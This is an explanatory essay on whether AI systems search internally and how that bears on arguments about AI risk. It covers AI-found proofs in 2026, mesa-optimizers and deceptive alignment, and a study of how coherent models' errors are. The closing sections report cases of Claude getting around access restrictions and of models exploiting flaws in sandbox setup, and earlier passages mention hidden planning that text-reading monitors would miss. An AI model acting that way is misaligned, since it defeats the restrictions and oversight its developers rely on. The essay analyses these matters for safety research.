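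A monitor that reads only the text would also miss any plan that stays inside the network. Hanna and Ameisen raise this possibility for models that pursue secret goals. They found little complex planning of this kind in Qwen-3, but the ability grew with model size. The largest model they looked inside had 14 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-R1.

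## The 2026 proofs found by teams of AI agents

A language model that checks its own reasoning can get both the idea and the check wrong. Developers can avoid part of this problem by building a search in which the model proposes candidates and an ordinary program tests them. AlphaProof did this in 2024, using Lean as the test. In the fall of 2026, much larger efforts that also relied on Lean settled two Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carried a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

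### AlphaEvolve's loop

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, shows the basic arrangement. It improves computer programs. A person supplies a program that works and a second program, the evaluator, which runs any candidate and gives it a score. AlphaEvolve then repeats three steps:

1. It takes some of the better programs from its records and puts them into a prompt for a language model.
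2. The model proposes a change to the code.
3. The evaluator runs and scores the changed program, which joins the records if it is promising.

The records also include programs that differ from the best ones but don't outperform them. This guards against the problem Minsky described in 1982, where a search that accepts only improvements may get stuck on a minor peak.

One well-known result concerns multiplying two four-by-four matrices, which are grids of numbers. The method taught in school takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. Splitting each four-by-four matrix into four two-by-two blocks, then using his method both to combine the blocks and to multiply them, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method for complex numbers that takes 48.

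The language model is the heuristic in this search. A random change to a program nearly always breaks it, but a model trained on a lot of code can propose changes that usually run and sometimes help. Writing the evaluator is much like encoding a problem for GPS. If the evaluator measures only how fast a program answers ten sample questions, the highest-scoring program may be one that has stored the ten answers.

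### How OpenAI divided the work on Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Millennium Prize problem is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity, meaning its speed grows without bound in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that it can. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains how the company organized the work.

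OpenAI started on September 1 with all the open Millennium problems and a few others. It divided its AI agents into groups whose members could message one another, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others that flows can break down.

One of the easier problems on the list concerned the Euler equations, which leave out a fluid's viscosity, or internal friction. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to show that such a flow can break down. The researchers then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising of the big problems, moved agents to it from the others, and gave them the Euler solution. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on. The successful group had received these insights and had about 10,000 agents working at once. It found its proof about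 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model, took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and verify it.

The cost was in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Credit is disputed because OpenAI began after hearing a rumor that turned out to be about unpublished work by the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

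The agents must have ignored nearly all the possible arguments without writing them down, because even 10,000 agents could not have searched every branch of so large a tree. If each step of a proof offered just ten plausible ideas, 10,000 agents with one branch each could cover every path for only four steps. OpenAI does not describe the agents as searching exhaustively.

The process OpenAI describes resembles best-first search, with people making some of the main decisions. They moved agents to the problem that looked closest to a solution and shared the most promising partial results between groups. They also used an easier problem as a guide to a harder one, as human mathematicians often do.

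Lean seems to have been used less in the search than it was in AlphaProof, where it checked every step. OpenAI mentions using it only after the agents had reached their proof. Until then, they presumably had to judge unfinished arguments by reading them and running calculations, which are less reliable than the final check in Lean.

The final test was also lenient, because the official problem has four versions and a proof of any one settles it. OpenAI's agents met this requirement by proving a version in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Under the rules, they had no reason to prefer a version without a force. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that on November 20 Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result, in which the flow breaks down with no outside force.

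### A proof in 17 million lines

On the same day, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from what mathematicians expect. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of the announcement. In it, Alpöge explains that he had been combining two ideas in a simplified version of the problem, or "toy setting". He guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem, and Claude then supplied tens of steps that astonished him.

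The argument descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov used to prove a similar statement about curves. Suppose a mathematician wants to show that a curve has few points of a certain kind. The method constructs a polynomial that is zero at every such point, several times over. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so if it has m repeats at each point:

number of points ≤ d ÷ m

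A polynomial of degree 1,000 whose zeros are each repeated ten times can therefore be zero at no more than 100 points. This example concerns points on a line, but the idea is the same for curves. The difficulty is that repeated zeros are found by differentiating the polynomial, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the new proof imitates the repeats with a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that carry functions from one group of symmetries to another. Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting the chain's length. For a sum over primes up to X, the length grows like √X, which is 1,000 when X is a million.

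Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code, which ran to about 17 million lines. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Volunteers had confirmed that the theorem in the code was exactly the Riemann hypothesis as defined in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, which experts had already examined. This rules out a correct proof of the wrong theorem, a danger raised by AlphaProof's translated problems. The proof also passed checks by several independently written programs. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo, in which one such program examined nearly 1.5 million declarations and found no errors.

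None of these programs takes a proof's length or readability into account. Alpöge first said that a version in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, he later called that figure a joke, and the real number was about 60,000. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 300,000 lines, so the original was more than 50 times longer than necessary.

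The Logic Theorist's test also ignored length, and doing so caused no harm there. But mathematicians also want a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to show them why it is true. Three days after the announcement, Maier wrote that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the whole argument. A 265-page guide that Rubinstein wrote with the help of AI models still assumed thirteen parts of the argument without proof, although the Lean code proves the theorem without those assumptions.

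### Was it search or recognition?

In all three cases, a system built on a language model generated candidates that a computer could test, but people influenced the candidates to different degrees.

| | AlphaEvolve | Navier–Stokes | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | A model's changes to earlier programs | Arguments from groups of agents, with people choosing where to concentrate | Alpöge's choice of setting and Claude's suggested steps |
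| Test | The evaluator's score | Probably the agents' own judgment at first, then Lean | Alpöge's and Claude's judgment, and Lean |
| Limit | Computing power | About 10,000 agents in the successful group | Computing power and one person's attention |
| What the test leaves out | Anything the evaluator does not score | Whether the flow needs an outside force | Length and intelligibility |

Alpöge's account sounds much more like recognition than search. His toy setting changed the problem space, as color did in the domino puzzle, and made a promising approach easier to see. After reporting Claude's suggestion of √X, he adds, "And yet, what else could it be?", much as a chess master might talk about a move that looks right at once.

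An earlier proof supports the same conclusion. In October OpenAI announced that AI had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had long expected that this would take new concepts. The AI instead found hidden connections between old ones, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). A model trained on much of published mathematics is well placed to find distant techniques that can be combined.

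But we would also expect a combination of old ideas from a search that tried a great many combinations. A thousand known techniques make 499,500 pairs, which is too many for one mathematician to try but not for thousands of agents. A finished proof doesn't show the failed attempts, and Alpöge's examples are suggestions that worked. Maier also gives a count of around 819,000 theorems and lemmas in the Lean code, and writing them must have involved a lot of trial and error. The agents probably chose the route by recognition and filled in many of the steps by search.

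### The machine in Minsky's story

In a story attributed to Minsky, a machine seizes the Earth's resources to work on this same hypothesis. The model behind the real proof worked under a mathematician's direction, and there are no reports that it seized any resources.

An earlier failure allows an even closer comparison with Minsky's machine, which would have responded to failure by looking for more hardware. Anthropic says it asked Claude to prove the hypothesis some months before Alpöge's announcement. Claude couldn't, but it reached a partial result, volunteered to write a paper on it, and recommended that a human number theorist check the work.

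On this reading, the story was wrong about what such a machine would be like. It was certainly wrong if it implied that proving the theorem would take a planet's worth of computers. The Navier–Stokes effort is harder to interpret. More computing power was useful there, as Omohundro's argument predicts, but OpenAI's researchers supplied it by moving agents from other problems, so the agents had less reason to acquire it themselves. OpenAI also isolated and monitored them, so their good behavior is weak evidence of what they would have done with more freedom.

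Yudkowsky is much more pessimistic. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he argues that the methods behind the proof should extend to anything "you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. His argument doesn't depend on Claude having misbehaved. He also points out that the Riemann hypothesis was the problem whose solution people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

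The mathematician Olle Häggström largely agrees. In *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026), he argues that mathematical ability has much in common with the ability to do AI research. Days before the announcement, the central forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was that somebody would settle the hypothesis in 2035. One could reply that the problem was easier than people had thought. Häggström quotes the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who accepts this but suggests that much more efficient AI algorithms may also be easier to find than people think.

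Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for the parts of AI research that have quick, exact tests. AlphaEvolve had already sped up a calculation used in training Google's Gemini models, which cut their training time by about 1%. Other parts are harder to test. Researchers may need weeks and a great deal of money to find out whether a new training method works at full scale, and small trials can mislead. No program can check whether a new model has acceptable goals as definitively as Lean can check a finished proof. The proof is therefore good evidence that AI can make rapid progress on hard problems with reliable tests, but weaker evidence about how fast it can improve AI as a whole.

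One proof that AI agents found without seizing resources is very weak evidence that such projects are harmless, unless somebody thought a seizure was almost certain. Suppose a person is undecided between the view that such a project is harmless and the view that it has some fixed chance of ending in a seizure. The table shows how confident that person should be in the harmless view after one project without a seizure.

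| Chance of a seizure on the other view | Confidence in the harmless view afterward |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 ÷ (1 + 0.9) = 53% |
| 50% | 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5) = 67% |
| 90% | 1 ÷ (1 + 0.1) = 91% |

Even this assumes that the project gave the machine a real opportunity to take more resources. Minsky's machine pursues one goal, needs more computing power than it has, and is free to take it. Alpöge and Claude reached their goal with the resources they had, so their success can't show what Claude would have done if it had badly needed more and could get it. The agents that broke out of OpenAI's hacking tests were closer to that position.

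## Which arguments about AI risk depend on search

Minsky's machine takes over the Earth because it has a goal and too little computing power. It could find its plan by generating and testing candidates or in some other way, and the argument would be the same. Some other arguments about AI risk do depend on the method, so they can be sorted by what they require. Those with the weakest requirements require only a flawed measure of success in training. Others require a system that competently pursues goals over many steps, by any mechanism. Those with the strongest requirements require a system that searches internally for whatever best serves a stable objective.

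### Flawed measures of success

An argument that needs only a flawed measure has four premises:

- Developers train a system to score well on some measure.
- The measure leaves out something people care about.
- In some situations, the behavior that scores best damages whatever the measure leaves out.
- Training makes high-scoring behavior more common.

If all four are true, the system will probably do such damage eventually. They can all be true of a system that never compares two options. Suppose developers train a robot to move boxes quickly, in rooms that often contain a vase. The finished robot might consist only of reflexes, such as "if the box is in the corner, push it straight to the doorway", and it would still break vases. Ruoss and colleagues' chess network had a similar but milder flaw, because it never learned to prefer a quicker checkmate.

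The search in this argument takes place in training, when an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network in whatever direction raises its score. When the search happens affects how surprising the damage can be. A robot with only reflexes can exploit only flaws that came up in training, or very similar ones, while a robot that searches as it acts could find a new flaw on its first day in an unfamiliar building.

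The premise that the measure leaves something out is easier to dispute. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) responds to Yudkowsky's claim that human values are fragile because omitting just one could ruin the future. She argues that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong. A child drawing from memory may leave out the nose, but a network trained on many photographs hardly ever does. Similarly, a programmer listing values may leave out vases, but a system that learned from a lot of human behavior probably would not. This reply is good where the training data show what people care about, but much less helpful where the reward comes from a short test, such as the check on final answers that DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero.

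### Pursuing goals over many steps

Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), sets out what he calls the usual argument that AI will seek power. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, and he presents the argument in order to criticize it. It goes roughly like this:

- Developers train a system to achieve many kinds of goals in many environments.
- Gaining power helps with most of those goals.
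- The system learns this as a general lesson and applies it in the real world.
- The system is capable enough to take power from people who want to keep it.

Amodei describes two ways a system might learn the lesson. It might acquire a tendency to seek power for its own sake, or it might reason about each task in a way that leads it to seek power as a means. Only the second resembles search. A system that cannot search could still learn the lesson as a habit, and gather power much as some people go on saving money they will never spend. But habits work best in familiar situations, and taking power from people who resist would probably involve many unfamiliar ones, so the premise about capability is harder to satisfy for such a system.

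Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also leave the mechanism open in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe intelligence as the ability to predict the world and to steer it toward chosen outcomes. A system steers well if it reaches the same outcome from many starting points, whether it does so by comparing plans, following learned habits or a mixture of the two. Evidence that a network contains no search tree therefore doesn't answer their argument. A much better answer would be evidence that the network gives up when somebody blocks its usual route.

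Amodei mainly objects that the usual argument assumes a system "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". In his account, language models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations from the text they learn from, and later training mostly selects among these. Training can also teach a model how to carry out a task, so it doesn't have to work out the means from the goal alone. This is close to Loosemore's earlier argument that many learned constraints would keep any one goal from dominating.

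Amodei considers misalignment a real risk but not an inevitable one. He expects models to develop many strange behaviors, some of them coherent and persistent, and some of those destructive. For example, a model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, or come to believe that it is in a video game whose object is to defeat everyone else. Neither case requires a search or a single overriding goal. His company trains such models, which gives him unusually good evidence about how they behave and a commercial interest in believing that the risk is manageable.

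Grace makes a related point without relying on how language models work. A system can push toward an outcome in many circumstances without taking every opportunity to bring it about. She calls such systems pseudo-agents, and she thinks every real goal-directed system is one, because exact utility maximization takes too much computation. Her example of a weak pseudo-agent is a machine that reliably tidies a house by following a huge number of if-then rules. It has no reason to find "new and strange routes" to a tidy house, and no rule that would lead it to improve itself.

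Omohundro argued that systems would repair inconsistencies in their own preferences and so become more like utility maximizers. Grace gives an example of a failed repair. A system prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value them equally. It now prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples, so its preferences are still circular. She suspects that failed repairs are rarer than successful ones, but says she does not know.

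Grace also doubts that customers would want a relentless maximizer. Employers often prefer people who predictably follow the rules to people who advance the company's interests in ways nobody foresaw. If maximizers tend to cause damage, buyers have a reason to choose something less zealous. Grace acknowledges that this reason is weaker when the damage falls on people other than the buyer, so buyers may still choose more zealous systems than would be good for everyone.

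In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questions whether advanced AI has to be an agent. He expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services, including the service of developing new services. Together these could do everything a superintelligent agent could do, but agents would be only one class of product. A service might use very powerful optimization and still have a narrow task. Deep Blue, for example, searched on an enormous scale, but only to choose chess moves. Search is therefore not sufficient for the dangers in the power-seeking argument, and it is not necessary either.

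Drexler thought a world of AI services would still be dangerous, because he expected the services to empower people with bad intentions and make dangerous agents easier to build. His least successful claim is that general-purpose agents would offer no compelling value. Companies now sell agents that will attempt almost any computer task a user describes, and customers evidently find them valuable. But most of these agents still work on tasks that a person has chosen, so they are closer to Drexler's services than to a machine with plans of its own.

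### An optimizer inside the network

The argument that depends most on search is about networks that learn to search without anyone intending it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on how it works, not on what it achieves. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because the cap does no searching itself and only its designer did.

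By this definition, the training process is an optimizer, because it searches through possible settings of a network's numbers. It might produce a network that is also an optimizer, which the researchers call a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below". They compare this to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes, though people have aims of their own and some decide not to have children.

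The argument for worrying about such networks has three main premises:

- Training produces a network that searches internally for actions that serve an objective.
- The objective agrees with the developers' measure in training but differs from it elsewhere.
- In new situations, the network remains capable and goes on pursuing its own objective.

In Hubinger and colleagues' example, developers train an agent to reach the doors in a maze, and every door in training is red. An agent whose objective is to reach red things would score as well in training as one whose objective is to reach doors. In a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red, the agent with the red objective would skillfully go to those objects instead of the doors.

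If the network doesn't search, the premise that it does is false, and the other two premises describe an inner objective that, by the researchers' definition, the network doesn't have. But it could still make the mistake in the maze, since an agent with a simple reflex to move toward anything red would also ignore the blue doors. Search adds the ability to reach red objects in mazes unlike any the agent has seen, perhaps by a long detour that first takes it farther away.

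Hubinger and colleagues recognize part of this problem in a footnote. They are ultimately worried about systems that optimize for something coherent and unsafe, and they assume that search gives a system enough structure to have coherent objectives. They call this assumption reasonable but leave open whether search is necessary or sufficient.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" describes deceptive alignment as among the most dangerous cases. In deceptive alignment, a network learns what its developers are measuring and scores well on it only as a means to a different objective. This requires much more than a simple preference, such as one for the color red. The network needs a lasting objective, an understanding of what its developers reward, and enough foresight to satisfy them now so that it can pursue its own objective later. A network that had learned only reflexes might happen to behave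 well in training and badly afterward, but it couldn't plan to.

### Would training produce an inner search?

Hubinger and colleagues give several reasons why training might produce a mesa-optimizer. One is that search copes well with variety. A heuristic has to be right in advance for every situation it covers, while a search can work out what to do in the situation at hand. They express this in a simple model, in which training chooses the amount of inner search, x, that does best:

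x* = arg max[x] ((P − f(x)) ÷ N + x)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P | The total optimization the training process can do, in bits |
| x | The optimization the network does for itself in each situation, in bits |
| f(x) | The training effort needed to produce a network that can do this |
| N | The number of different situations |

Each bit of optimization halves the remaining possibilities. A search built during training is available in full in all N situations, but the rest of the training effort goes into heuristics and has to be divided among those situations.

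Suppose training can supply 1,000 bits, and building each bit of inner search uses 50 of them. The table shows the total optimization in each situation.

| Number of situations | Heuristics only (x = 0) | Half the effort on each (x = 10) | Search only (x = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 60 | 20 |
| 50 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10.5 | 20 |

Heuristics do much better than search when there are few situations and much worse when there are many. The researchers describe this as a toy model with questionable assumptions. The most important is that every situation requires completely different behavior, so a heuristic for one is worthless in the others. In chess, a habit of protecting the queen helps in a great many positions, so the model exaggerates how much a chess network would gain from search.

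In 2019, some researchers thought that a network would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search to play chess well. This was partly right at best. Networks now play strong chess from a single evaluation, and one of them shows look-ahead in selected puzzles, but nobody has found a full tree search inside it.

Compression is another reason to expect search. A short procedure for solving any maze can take up much less space than a list of every turn in one long maze. If training favors compact solutions, it may produce the general procedure even when it uses only one maze. Also, people plan, so a network that learns to predict people may acquire planning machinery that it can also use for itself. This seems especially relevant to language models, which learn from human writing.

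Some AI safety researchers reject the argument from compression because it leaves out the time and memory needed to run the compact program. A very short program can sort a pack of cards by shuffling it until it happens to be in order. With just 20 different cards, this would take more than two billion billion shuffles on average, or about 77,000 years at a million shuffles a second. Programmers often accept slow code because short code is easier to write and understand. But gradient descent, the usual method of training a network, adjusts the numbers in a structure whose size and number of layers are already fixed. Any computation and memory that the network uses to compare candidates is unavailable for heuristics that might give a better answer directly. On this view, training is more likely to produce a large collection of heuristics than a search procedure.

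Hubinger and colleagues anticipated some of this. They thought that penalizing computing time would favor heuristics worked out in advance. They also thought that training might never produce a search procedure if a partial one is useless, because gradient descent improves the network in small steps. The Sokoban agent suggests how training might get past that obstacle. A pattern of weights that extends a route by one square could be somewhat useful before the rest of the planner exists.

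A common reply is that a network could combine the two approaches by learning many heuristics about what usually works and using them to search much more efficiently. Newell and Simon would have expected this, and it fits the evidence from the Sokoban agent. Part of the objection about how much computation search requires also doesn't apply to language models that write out their reasoning, because they are not limited to a single pass through the network.

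Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "search", which can mean evaluating many candidates and returning the best or, more broadly, any general method that takes a goal and returns a good plan. A person working on a hard problem may consider only a few dozen possible solutions and spend most of the time on subproblems and analogies. This is hardly search in the narrow sense, but it is in the broad one. Newell and Simon used the word at least that broadly.

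The broad sense of search is more relevant to inner optimizers. A network that could find a good plan for almost any objective would be worrying even if it considered only three candidate plans. The objection about how much computation search requires is good evidence against a network that evaluates millions of plans in one pass, but weaker evidence against one that plans efficiently.

### Do failures become more coherent?

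If an AI system has a stable objective that its developers did not intend, its failures should have something in common. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether models make the same mistake every time or different mistakes on different attempts. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the target, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. The researchers call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". They used several versions of the formula, and the table applies the simplest to an invented model that should answer 10.

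| Model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0% |
| 12 or 16, equally often | 16 | 4 | 20 | 20% |
| 6 or 14, equally often | 0 | 16 | 16 | 100% |
| 9.9 or 10.1, equally often | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100% |

The experiments tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks, and questions about AI safety. In most experiments, each model answered each question at least 30 times.

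Error-incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning and with the number of actions they took. Harder questions take more reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same science question, splitting them into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were noticeably more scattered.

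*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation of that comparison. A long chain of plausible reasoning may justify more of the possible answers than a short one. If so, the pattern comes from the questions rather than the models. This is a fair objection to conclusions about what reasoning does to a model, but the errors after long reasoning were still more varied, which is relevant to someone who only wants to know what to expect.

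The results on model size are less clear. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors on easy questions became more consistent, while their errors on the hardest questions became somewhat less consistent, though that trend was noisy. RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, pointed out that in Google's Gemma 3 models, incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions. He also objected to the measure itself. A nearly perfect model can have an error-incoherence of 100%, as the last row of the table shows, so a high figure does not mean that a model is incompetent or harmless. The researchers replied that they agreed with some of the criticisms, that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and that they had overstated some of the implications for superintelligence.

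The study mainly bears on arguments that assume a system will pursue one wrong goal, whether by search or otherwise. It counts against the idea that current models' mistakes all serve a single hidden objective. But it compares separate attempts, and a dangerous plan needs consistency only within one attempt. A model that skillfully pursued a different harmful goal in each attempt would score as highly incoherent on the study's measure. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main finding but argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure, with different causes and remedies.

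Amodei writes that AI systems are becoming more coherent over long periods because lengthy tasks require it. The two claims are compatible, because a model can complete longer tasks than its predecessors did while its remaining errors become more scattered.

One of the experiments bears more directly on inner search. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate the steps an optimizer takes to find the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers interpret this as networks learning the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. RobertM replied that the smaller networks had missed the target because they lacked ability, so their bias is little evidence about misaligned goals. His objection seems right, but the experiment is still some evidence that training a network to act like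 an optimizer does not immediately produce a reliable one.

Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the scatter in its errors, with variance falling in inverse proportion to the number of answers. If bias² is 4 and variance is 16, for example, error-incoherence is 80%. Averaging 16 answers reduces the variance to 1 and the error-incoherence to 20%, but doesn't change the bias. An agent acting in the world often can't average away its errors, because some actions, such as breaking a vase, can't be undone.

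The study does not weaken the argument from flawed measures, because the researchers chose tasks with well-defined targets and believed that the measures had no serious flaws. A better model matches its developers' measure more closely, including any mistakes in it. Where a measure is flawed, the researchers expect the resulting bias to make up most of the remaining error as models improve, because the other errors will shrink.

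### Getting around restrictions

Evidence of how models behave in practice bears more directly on whether they choose means that nobody planned. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude took actions on real websites and servers that it should not have taken. In two of the four categories Anthropic lists, Claude got around a restriction that blocked its access to information. Anthropic says the cases it identified had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the security incidents it reported earlier that year.

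These cases support the premise that capable systems look for another way to finish a task when someone blocks the first. Minsky warned in 1984 about letting a servant choose the means, and in these cases the systems chose means that their makers had not approved. But getting past a barrier to finish a task is much narrower than seeking power in general, and examples alone cannot show how common the behavior is.

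They also don't show that Claude contains an inner optimizer. A model could learn a general habit of trying something else when a tool rejects a request. It could also consider alternatives in its written reasoning, which would be a search, but in service of a task a person had set. If training rewarded finished tasks without checking how the model finished them, that flawed measure of success would be enough to explain the behavior.

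Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a related check on recent internal tests of models it had not yet released. In tests run inside the company's sandbox software, which is meant to isolate a model from other systems, automated monitors found no case of a model breaking through the software to reach something it was not supposed to. They did find that models had exploited various mistakes people had made in setting up the sandboxes, though no outside system was compromised as a result.

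Using an opening is weaker evidence of determined pursuit than looking for one, and habit could explain either if the openings resembled those in training. Researchers could learn more by giving a model a new kind of restriction that it could get around in only one way, through several unfamiliar steps. A model that relied on habit would probably fail. Success would show the kind of competence that the power-seeking argument requires, but researchers would still have to examine the network or the model's written reasoning to find out whether it had searched.
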